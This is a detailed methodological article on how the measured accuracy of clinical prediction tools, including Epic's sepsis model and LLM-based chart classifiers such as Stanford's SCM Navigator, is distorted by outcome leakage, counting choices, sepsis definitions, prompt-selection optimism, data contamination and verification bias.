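Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 3 pm, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders in the electronic record as an input, so its next score rises above the threshold. At 5 pm a laboratory result shows organ dysfunction, and the patient now meets the formal definition of sepsis. A study that counts every score before 5 pm will credit the model with nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment.

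Outcome leakage, also called label leakage, occurs when a tool's input includes information that exists only because someone has already recognised the outcome. Tools that read notes are especially prone to it, because a surgeon may write "antibiotics started for wound infection". That sentence is ideal evidence for a surveillance list, but it is written too late to be useful for an early warning.

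Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on the first version of Epic's model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and the same threshold of 6. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate blood test (which helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the formal criteria. The table shows the results for three cut-off times.

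| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first of those orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the top two rows, so differences in timing could account for much of the original dispute. The middle row nearly matches the 0.63 from 2021, which suggests that the earlier study also counted scores up to the onset of sepsis. The university's news article, however, says that study counted only scores from before a clinician intervened. In the bottom row, the PPV is about the same as the prevalence, so staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

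Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop, because the record contains less information of any kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so perhaps two-fifths of Epic's drop is due to its use of orders. Patients with sepsis may also have had less time to reach a high score. Half of them met the criteria within five hours, while half of the other patients stayed for 86 hours or more.

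The AUROC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before a blood culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids. Doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect a serious infection, so the model's scores may have reflected that suspicion. But clinicians ordered fluids in only 29% of sepsis cases and cultures in 72%, so the fluids cut-off also removed fewer scores.

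### Six hours or the whole stay

Researchers must also decide how soon after a flag the condition has to appear. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version on 145,885 visits to the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston. They used Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits.

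| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time in the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
| False alerts | 6,633 | 4,930 |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |

The longer window makes the PPV four times as high. The difference comes from 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came after onset or more than six hours before it. Counting only alerts in the six hours before onset makes these patients false positives and also leaves them out of the total number of sepsis cases, which inflates the sensitivity. Of all 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 10% had an alert in the six hours before onset.

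However, Ostermayer and colleagues report inconsistent counts. Elsewhere they say that the alert came up to six hours before sepsis in 1,126 visits, not 550, which would make the PPV about 16%. They also say that in half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and that the median lead time was zero minutes. The 31.4% figure therefore describes how often a flagged patient had sepsis at some point, and a doctor who read it as the chance of a useful warning would greatly overestimate that chance.

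### The 2026 pooled estimate

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Most concern other tools, such as those that predict readmissions or missed appointments, and only three, covering 11 sites, tested the sepsis model. The pooled AUROC from these three studies was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson objected that the review mostly covers first-generation models. This is true for sepsis, as all three studies tested the first version.

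The pooled figure also rests on less independent evidence than the number of sites, 11, suggests, because two of the three studies are the Michigan studies, which used the same hospital over overlapping dates. The third covers the nine hospitals where sicker patients made the model less accurate, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues also had to choose one AUROC from Kamran and colleagues' paper. They used 0.62, but the paper also reports 0.87 and 0.47 for the same patients.

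The two Michigan studies found PPVs of 12% and 8% at the same threshold in the same hospital, although Patel and colleagues cite them to show that a threshold can perform differently at different sites. Sepsis was less common in the later study (4.9% against 6.6%), which alone would lower the PPV from 12% to about 9%. The prevalence depended partly on the researchers' choices, because the two teams defined sepsis differently and Kamran and colleagues excluded patients who already had it on admission.

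### Counting patients or counting scores

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which it trained to predict Sepsis-3. This version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, as all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study did. At every site, the second version did better than the first on the same patients. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%.

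The team scored the second version in two ways. Per-encounter scoring counts each patient once per encounter, and a flag is correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. Per-score scoring counts every 15-minute score separately, and each is correct only if sepsis follows within a fixed time. For each site, the team used the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases per encounter.

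| Health system | AUROC per encounter | PPV per encounter | AUROC per score, 12 hours | PPV per score, 12 hours | High scores per correct one, 12 hours | High scores per correct one, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 0.75 | 3% | 35 | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 0.81 | 4% | 26 | 60 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 0.84 | 5% | 22 | 24 |
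| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 0.85 | 5% | 21 | 43 |

If a patient's score stays above the threshold for the ten hours before sepsis begins, counting by encounter gives one correct flag, while counting by score gives 40 high scores. If a high score is correct only when sepsis begins within four hours, the last 16 are correct and the first 24 are false positives, so even a patient whom the model identified early lowers the PPV. Patients without sepsis can also produce long runs of high scores, all of them false positives.

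Neither count matches the number of alerts a nurse sees, because hospitals usually silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger gap. They ran the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one. Per prediction, with an eight-hour limit, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one.

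Tuttle and colleagues argue that per-patient scoring is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay were not counted. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score from the whole stay, but the median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

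The Boston team also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This is a harder test than Wong and colleagues' because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. High scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, but that pattern can't raise the measured accuracy when patients are compared within the same hour. The lack of local retraining may also have lowered the results.

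When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can silence the alert that would have been useful. A hospital could therefore make its alerts less accurate by silencing them this way, even if it doesn't change the model.

Exclusions also affect measured accuracy. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%.

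### One set of scores under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained the second version to predict Sepsis-3, using about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They then ran it silently there and judged its scores for 198,494 later encounters against Sepsis-3 and two other definitions: SEP-1, the basis for reporting the quality of hospitals' sepsis care in the US, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for public health surveillance.

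| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs were calculated at thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. For Sepsis-3, the balanced threshold flagged 21% of all encounters, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

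The model distinguished septic from non-septic patients best under SEP-1, but its PPV was higher under Sepsis-3 because more than twice as many patients met that definition as met SEP-1. The odds of sepsis after a flag were about 6 times the baseline odds under SEP-1 and about 4 times under Sepsis-3. If SEP-1 sepsis had been as common as Sepsis-3 sepsis, the model's PPV under SEP-1 would have been about 15%. Changing the definition can therefore affect PPV in the same way as a shift in prevalence, even though the patients are the same.

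Epic's own tests of the second version found AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 and PPVs of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20%. Epic and the hospital used the same outcome definition and unit of counting, and the hospital's accuracy was no lower than Epic had reported. Local retraining probably helped too, so consistent definitions cannot explain all of the agreement.

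The second version's accuracy also seems to depend less on clinicians' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting scores at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they stopped at the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis overlooks this result.

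A warning before the formal onset of sepsis may still come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A median warning of 3.4 hours before onset would come well after that. But seven hours is probably too strict a target, because clinicians reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than those on a busy ward.

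Sepsis-3 also depends on clinicians' decisions, because these studies counted an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a septic patient whose infection clinicians miss and never treat, the flag counts as a false positive. Conversely, if clinicians see the alerts, an alert may prompt them to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, and the flag then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

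### When an LLM supplies the reference labels

Few hospitals can check thousands of charts by hand, so some researchers use an LLM to produce the reference labels. In simulations by Chavoshi and colleagues, the LLM's labeling errors could make a perfect diagnostic model appear to miss nearly half of all cases when disease was rare.

A perfect model flags exactly the patients who have the condition, so its measured sensitivity equals the LLM's own PPV, which falls as the condition gets rarer. Its measured specificity equals the LLM's negative predictive value, which falls when the condition is very common. (Chavoshi and colleagues' abstract says that an LLM with 95% specificity gives a measured sensitivity of 53% at 10% prevalence. The correct figure is 69%, and 53% goes with a specificity of 90%, as their results section says.)

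If a tool makes mistakes, its measured accuracy depends on whether the labels are wrong for the same patients. Suppose the imaginary hospital uses an LLM to label all 10,000 charts. The LLM labels the 200 infected patients correctly but also labels 196 (2%) of the 9,800 uninfected patients as infected. The infection tool still flags 670 patients.

| | Perfect labels | LLM's mistakes unrelated to the tool's | LLM's mistakes all shared with the tool |
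|---|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled as infected | 200 | 396 | 396 |
| Flagged patients among them | 180 | 190 | 376 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 48% | 95% |
| Measured PPV | 27% | 28% | 56% |

If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, the measured PPV is nearly right, but the tool appears to miss half of all infections. The tool looks excellent if both make the same mistakes, but its measured PPV is then twice the true one. Chavoshi and colleagues assumed unrelated mistakes in their random trials, although they also calculated the limits for the most and least possible agreement. When the tool and the labeller are both LLMs reading the same notes, they seem likely to share at least some mistakes. For example, a note describing a red but healing wound may well mislead both.

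Missed infections would distort measured accuracy less than the LLM's false positives. If the LLM overlooked 20 of the 200 infections at random and made no other mistakes, the measured PPV would be 24%, and measured sensitivity and specificity would hardly change. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore recommend that prompts for labeling rare conditions with an LLM be written mainly to avoid false positives.

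## Choosing prompts and models on a small development set

Suppose the imaginary hospital's staff wrote 20 prompts for their infection tool. They ran each one on the same 400 charts, kept the one that made the fewest mistakes, and reported its sensitivity and specificity from those charts. Those figures are likely to be too high, even though the LLM's weights never changed, because the chosen prompt probably did well on those charts partly by chance.

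Choosing a prompt on some charts biases its score on those charts, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares choosing a prompt to tuning the settings of a conventional model. Even a team that only writes prompts therefore needs separate test data.

This selection optimism would occur even if the patients didn't change. If the staff drew another 400 charts from the same population in the same way, the winning prompt would probably make more mistakes on them than on the first 400. Differences in case mix, records or outcome definitions could lower accuracy further once the tool went live. A hospital that has only the accuracy figures from the first 400 charts and from live use can't tell how much of the drop came from each cause.

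### The best of 20 equally good prompts

Suppose all 20 prompts have a true specificity of 90%, and the staff test each on 100 patients without the condition. Chance alone gives each measured specificity a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so it will show a specificity of 95.6%. (That uses the normal curve. An exact calculation gives 95.2%.)

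At 5% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the tool finds 450 true cases per 10,000 patients. Its true specificity of 90% produces 950 false positives, for a PPV of 32%. The winner's apparent specificity would imply only 418 false positives and a PPV of 52%. The hospital would therefore expect about half of the tool's flags to be wrong, when about two-thirds would be.

The table shows how the effect varies, using the same true specificity, sensitivity and prevalence throughout.

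| How the staff chose the prompt | Specificity it shows on average | Apparent PPV |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fixed in advance, 100 non-cases | 90.0% | 32% |
| Best of 4, independent errors, 100 non-cases | 93.1% | 41% |
| Best of 20, independent errors, 100 non-cases | 95.6% | 52% |
| Best of 20, half the error variance shared, 100 non-cases | 94.0% | 44% |
| Best of 20, independent errors, 400 non-cases | 92.8% | 40% |

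Models and cut-offs count as candidates too. Five models, four prompts and three cut-offs make 60 combinations, far more than the five models a Stanford team compared on 232 cases, though that team also revised its prompt along the way.

Real prompts make correlated errors because they ask the same question about the same charts, often of the same model. Most of them may misclassify a red but healing wound, for example. If all 20 made identical mistakes, they would have the same measured specificity, and picking the "best" would add no optimism. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied prompts that an LLM had rewritten from a common starting point and found that roughly half the noise in their measured gains was common to all of them. The table therefore includes a row for prompts that share half their noise.

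Even when the prompts share errors, however, all 20 will seem better than they are if few of the 100 non-case charts happen to resemble cases.

### What happens in real prompt searches

Hu and Tang had small open models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite only if it scored better on a fixed set of cases. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang then scored the final prompts on 600 cases not used in the search. When the fixed set had 16 cases, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the unused cases. The gap fell to 1 to 5 points when the set had 256 cases.

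The next table shows searches that started from an already good prompt. GEPA is an automated prompt optimiser that generates new instructions based on a model's mistakes. Each cell gives the gain in percentage points, first on the selection cases and then on unused cases.

| Search and task | 16 selection cases | 256 selection cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting, question types | 12.5 → −2.2 | 5.4 → 4.3 |
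| Self-rewriting, bank queries | 14.1 → 0.0 | 3.3 → 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 25.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 → 4.1 | 3.7 → 1.9 |

Prompt tuning can help. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, one model gained 37 to 39 real points on question types, nearly all of it from the first rewrite. Later rewrites mostly made results worse. A team trying to gain the last few points from a decent prompt is therefore most likely to mistake luck for progress.

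The gap is smaller with larger test sets. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law exam questions. The best prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Choosing the best prompt probably inflated its score by less than that, because the reference value weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so part of the gap is the best prompt's real advantage over the others.

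Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who audited AI scribes, give the clearest clinical example in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They used a GEPA-style search to improve a prompt that checks AI-drafted notes for missing facts. The prompt it selected from 21 candidates wrongly flagged 2 of 22 complete notes, a false positive rate of 9.1%. On consultations that the search had not used, the same prompt wrongly flagged complete notes in 49 of 224 judgements (21.9%) and flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions. Its flags therefore gave almost no information about whether a fact was missing.

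A prompt with an actual false positive rate of 21.9% would have about a one-in-nine chance of flagging two or fewer of 22 complete notes. With 21 candidates to choose from, a count that low is not surprising.

In a later search, Fox and colleagues used separate consultations for writing prompts, choosing between them and testing the winner. On the 20 consultations used for choosing, one winning prompt caught 12 of 48 omissions, while the original caught 1. That difference was highly statistically significant. But on the 47 test consultations, the new prompt caught 11 of 131 omissions and the original caught 17. The search ran each note only once, while the final test ran each note eight times, so the original may have looked unusually bad during the search. In another part of the same experiment, the prompt grew from 564 characters to 3,183 characters of sensible clinical advice but was no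 better on the test consultations.

Outside medicine, the results are mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one search raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.78 on the questions used for selection, but F1 on unused questions fell by about three points. A different search, on mathematics problems, improved scores on both sets. A small set can also fail to show a real difference between configurations. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompt configurations each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by eight points on 120 new ones.

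*Decoding Complications*, which describes an LLM classifier for free-text entries in stroke registries, is a more reassuring case. Its developers used 1,000 entries, and their final labels reached an F1 of 96.5% on 300 held-out ones. But their prompt revision shows that choosing prompts by F1 can also lower PPV. The revision raised F1 from 88.9% to 92.4% because sensitivity rose from 83.3% to 92.9%, even though PPV fell from 95.3% to 91.9%.

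### No false positives in 50 charts

A small development set can mislead even if the staff test only one prompt. If a tool produces no false positives in 50 non-cases, its measured specificity is 100%, and so is the PPV calculated from it at any prevalence. But a tool with a false positive rate of 6% would produce no false positives in 50 non-cases about 5% of the time (0.94^50). The usual shortcut is that zero false positives in n non-cases is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3/n.

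At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, 10,000 patients include 100 cases, and the tool flags 90 of them. A false positive rate of 6% adds 594 wrong flags among the other 9,900. The true PPV could therefore be as low as 13%. To be reasonably sure of a PPV of at least 50%, the staff would need to test the tool on about 330 non-cases and get no false positives.

Any confidence interval for specificity should therefore be put through the PPV formula as well. The imaginary hospital measured a specificity of 95% on 300 uninfected patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. At 2% prevalence, those limits give PPVs of 19% and 38%, so reviewers might open anywhere from 2.7 to 5.4 charts per infection. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, because its interval of 83% to 94% only moves the PPV between 25% and 28%.

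The interval for PPV calculated directly from the 105 flags in the development set is 78% to 91%. It applies only where a quarter of patients have infections, and it is far above the 27% that the formula predicts for routine use.

These intervals also assume that the staff fixed the prompt beforehand. If they picked the best of 20 prompts, the whole interval is too high, so reporting it alongside the winning prompt's score doesn't correct the bias.

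### How much the output depends on the prompt and the model

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) compared three prompts and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on hospital discharge summaries. One prompt described the task in prose, one told the model to quote its evidence first, and one was a questionnaire. All three asked for the same information, and Murin turned off random sampling, so differences in output came from the prompt or the model.

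When the larger model chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories, changing the prompt changed its answer on about one note in eight. The larger and smaller models gave different answers on nearly half the notes. The larger model's answer was probably better on some of these, since it used vague "other" categories much less often.

Murin also asked for 17 findings, each labelled "yes", "no" or "not documented". When prompts disagreed, 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and merging those two labels removed them. A tool that only decides whether to flag a case treats both labels as a non-flag, so it should be more stable than the three-way results suggest. With the labels merged, the median kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was still noticeably lower between models, at about 0.7, than between prompts on the larger model, at 0.91.

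Murin had no human labels, so these figures measure consistency, and two prompts can agree on a wrong answer. But small inconsistencies matter when a condition is rare. Suppose the imaginary hospital rewords its prompt, and the new version flags every patient the old one did plus 1% of all uninfected patients. That adds 98 false positives per 10,000 patients and lowers PPV from 27% to 23%.

Very small edits to a prompt can change a model's output. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, cite a radiology study in which replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in a request to grade liver findings substantially changed the output. They also warn that a supplier can switch between versions of a model under the same name without notice. The specificity a hospital measured applies only to the prompt and model version it tested, so it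 has to be measured again when the version changes.

### Test data that the model has already seen

An LLM's developers may have trained it on the test records, particularly if the records are public. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies and found that 40% tested LLMs on public data.

Many clinical studies use MIMIC, a research database of de-identified hospital records. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested whether models could continue MIMIC passages word for word. Me-LLaMA, a model with additional medical training, reproduced 15.3% of passages from MIMIC-III on a 30-token measure, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, a general model. A medical model may therefore score higher than a general one on MIMIC partly because it has memorized the text.

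Checking a commercial model for earlier exposure to the records is harder. *EarlyDx* (2026) cut radiology reports in half and asked models to finish them. It also compared each continuation with an unrelated report, to allow for stock phrases. It found no sign of memorisation in its open-weight model, but could not rule out earlier exposure for the commercial ones. This kind of test also would not detect a model that had learned from a record but could not recite it.

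A model that remembers a note from its training data doesn't necessarily have the right label for it, so this exposure may inflate some scores only slightly. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) cites a growing literature showing that leaked test data raises scores in general. There is little direct evidence, however, on how much it raises the PPV of clinical classifiers. A hospital that tests on its own unpublished charts mostly avoids the problem.

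### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a locked test set. Staff set some charts aside before writing any prompts, choose the prompt, model and cut-off using the remaining charts, and then test that combination once on the locked charts. All notes about one patient should be in the same set. The people writing prompts shouldn't see the locked charts because, as Park and colleagues point out, they may write prompts that suit the cases they remember. If staff change the prompt because they dislike the result and then test again on the locked charts, those charts have become part of the development set.

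Setting charts aside for a final test makes both the development set and the test set smaller. If the hospital kept 150 of its 300 uninfected patients for the final test and again measured a specificity of about 95%, the plausible PPV at 2% prevalence would range from 16% to 42%. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused cases were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still typically off by about six points.

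Nested validation makes fuller use of the charts. Staff divide them into, for example, five groups, choose the best prompt on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. The average score estimates how well their method of choosing prompts works, which may differ from the accuracy of the one prompt they finally deploy. Staff must repeat every step of the choice in each round without using the test group, which they can't do if they wrote their prompts after reading the mistakes on all 400 charts. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of cases.

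*ESPO* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive check for choosing among about ten prompts with 30 examples. It resamples them 20 times and keeps the prompt that wins most often. This guards against choosing a prompt that won because of one or two odd cases, but it can't detect that all 30 examples were unusually easy for that prompt, because every resample draws on the same 30.

Fixing the prompt before testing eliminates selection optimism, but it gives up any real improvement from tuning and leaves the uncertainty from a small sample. Hu and Tang tested a compromise, stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, but these rules did no better over a whole search than keeping whichever prompt scored best.

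Readers of published studies often can't tell whether a team took any of these precautions. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, examined 159 studies in leading medical journals, and only 21 clearly reported whether the researchers had used any test data in training or prompt tuning. Park and colleagues, in their checklist, ask researchers to disclose this and how many rounds of prompt revision they did.

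These remedies don't make an unrepresentative development set representative. If the imaginary hospital had held out a random half of its 400 charts, about a quarter of the patients in that half would have had infections, as in the full set. Both halves would also lack the unfinished notes that the live tool receives and any look-alikes that staff had left out. The chosen prompt could have a PPV of 86% on the held-out charts, with no selection optimism, but only 27% in routine use.

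## An LLM triage tool for surgical patients before and after deployment

SCM Navigator is a Stanford tool that flags surgical patients whom a hospital physician should help look after. Published results cover both its development set and routine use. Nearly all of its flags were correct on the development set, but physicians rejected about four in ten in routine use. Wang and colleagues give enough counts to work out where most of the difference probably came from.

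### The rubric

SCM Navigator's prompt contains ten criteria, any one of which makes a patient "Affirmative":

- a history of stroke, heart failure, coronary artery disease, diabetes, high blood pressure, dementia, inflammatory bowel disease or a serious irregular heartbeat (eight criteria)
- current treatment with a biologic drug or with medication for cancer (two criteria)

A patient who meets none of these is a "Maybe" if they have, for example, an active cancer or at least three other serious illnesses, such as sleep apnoea and chronic lung disease. Everyone else is "Negative".

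This rubric is generous because diabetes alone is enough to meet it, however mild the diabetes or small the operation. A physician would probably consider the severity of the diabetes and the size of the operation, but the prompt tells the model to apply the criteria strictly and not to "infer the patient's medical needs".

The prompt also has some flaws. It lists high blood pressure as an "Affirmative" criterion and well-controlled high blood pressure as a "Maybe" criterion, but "Maybe" applies only to patients who meet no "Affirmative" criterion. If the prompt is read literally, the "Maybe" rule for blood pressure can never take effect, because every patient it describes already has high blood pressure. The prompt spells out "CMY" as "chronic metabolic syndrome", although in a line about heart failure it almost certainly means cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The prompt omits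 chronic kidney disease, which is in the team's table of clinical criteria, so a patient with kidney disease and no other listed illness would presumably get a "Negative".

The model is instructed to give a negative answer if the notes don't support a criterion, so thin notes tend to lead to missed patients. If the software can't parse the model's answer, it records "Maybe", which counts as a flag.

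### Accuracy on the development set

The team tried five OpenAI models and chose o3-mini, a small model that reasons in text before it answers. Its accuracy was 0.96 and its sensitivity 0.91 on the 232 development cases, measured against the chart reviewers' consensus. The better models had specificities of 0.95 to 0.99.

These figures imply a prevalence and a PPV, although rounding makes both approximate. If o3-mini's specificity was 0.99, the formula for accuracy becomes:

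0.96 = 0.91 × prev + 0.99 × (1 − prev)

This gives a prevalence of about 38% and, by the PPV formula, a PPV of 98%. Both results are sensitive to the specificity. At a specificity of 0.98, prevalence would be 29% and PPV 95%. At 0.97, prevalence would be 17% and PPV 86%.

The higher values are more likely. Wang and colleagues also scored the decisions physicians made about the same patients before the tool existed. The physicians had found only 55% of the eligible patients, with an accuracy of 0.75 and even fewer false positives than o3-mini. Those results would require a prevalence of about 56%, so the published figures aren't quite consistent, but they suggest that eligible patients were common. The calculations below use 38% and 98%.

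At that prevalence, the development set had about 145 ineligible patients, so a specificity of 0.99 means one or two false positives. A tool with a true specificity of 0.95 could have produced so few by chance. The team also chose the model and revised the prompt using these cases, which probably inflated the figures somewhat.

### Results in routine use

Once the tool was live, physicians could record whether they thought each patient needed co-management. They did so for 1,077 of the first 6,193 cases.

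| Tool's output | All cases | Cases with feedback | Physician said yes | Physician said no | Share yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1,429 | 435 | 272 | 163 | 63% |
| Maybe | 153 | 52 | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| Negative | 4,611 | 590 | 19 | 571 | 3% |
| Total | 6,193 | 1,077 | 303 | 774 | 28% |

Counting both "Affirmative" and "Maybe" as flags gives 284 true positives and 203 false positives. Sensitivity was 0.94 (284 of 303), specificity 0.74 (571 of 774) and PPV 0.58 (284 of 487). Parts of the paper's text give 163 false positives and a specificity of 0.78 instead, because they leave out the 40 "Maybe" flags that physicians rejected.

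Shah and colleagues report that 77.9% of the feedback on this tool was positive, meaning that a clinician agreed the patient may be suitable for a consultation. This figure is much closer to the overall rate of agreement in the table, 79% (855 of 1,077), than to a PPV, though the definition sounds like that of a PPV. Two-thirds of those 855 agreements concern patients the tool did not flag.

### Correcting for uneven feedback

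Physicians gave feedback on 31% of flagged patients but only 13% of unflagged ones. As a result, flagged patients make up 45% of the cases with feedback, though they are 26% of all cases. Checking flagged cases more often than unflagged ones causes a distortion called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the problem with an imaginary cancer screening programme of 500 people. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Begg and Greenes's standard correction assumes that, within each scan group, cancer is as common in people who had no biopsy as in those who did. It therefore estimates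 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, which changes the sensitivity to 57% and the specificity to 91%.

The same method works for SCM Navigator's three outputs:

- Affirmative: 1,429 × 272 / 435 = 894 eligible patients
- Maybe: 153 × 12 / 52 = 35 eligible patients
- Negative: 4,611 × 19 / 590 = 148 eligible patients

The total is 1,077 eligible patients, which happens to equal the number of cases with feedback. The table compares the results.

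| Measure | Cases with feedback | Reweighted to all 6,193 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 28% | 17% |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| PPV | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The tool misses more eligible patients and wrongly flags a smaller share of ineligible ones than the raw figures suggest. PPV depends only on flagged patients, so the number of unflagged patients the physicians checked doesn't affect it. It still changes slightly because physicians commented on "Maybe" flags a little more often than on "Affirmative" ones.

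*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans et al., 2022) found a similar pattern in a prostate cancer screening study. Correcting for verification bias raised the specificity of every test and left PPV about the same. Sensitivity also stayed about the same, but only one of the 221 men with three negative tests had a biopsy, so the study had almost no information about missed cancers. The paper recommends checking a random sample of people with negative results. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the same correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely affected specificity.

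The correction can be unstable when a study has found few false negatives. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The Stanford estimate is more stable because it is based on 19 false negatives, and one more or one fewer would change the corrected sensitivity by less than a percentage point. The plausible range due to chance is still about 80% to 91%.

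A more serious weakness is the assumption that physicians gave feedback at random within each output level. They may have commented more often when they disagreed with the tool. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that enthusiastic physicians may have given more than their share of the feedback, so it may disproportionately reflect their habits.

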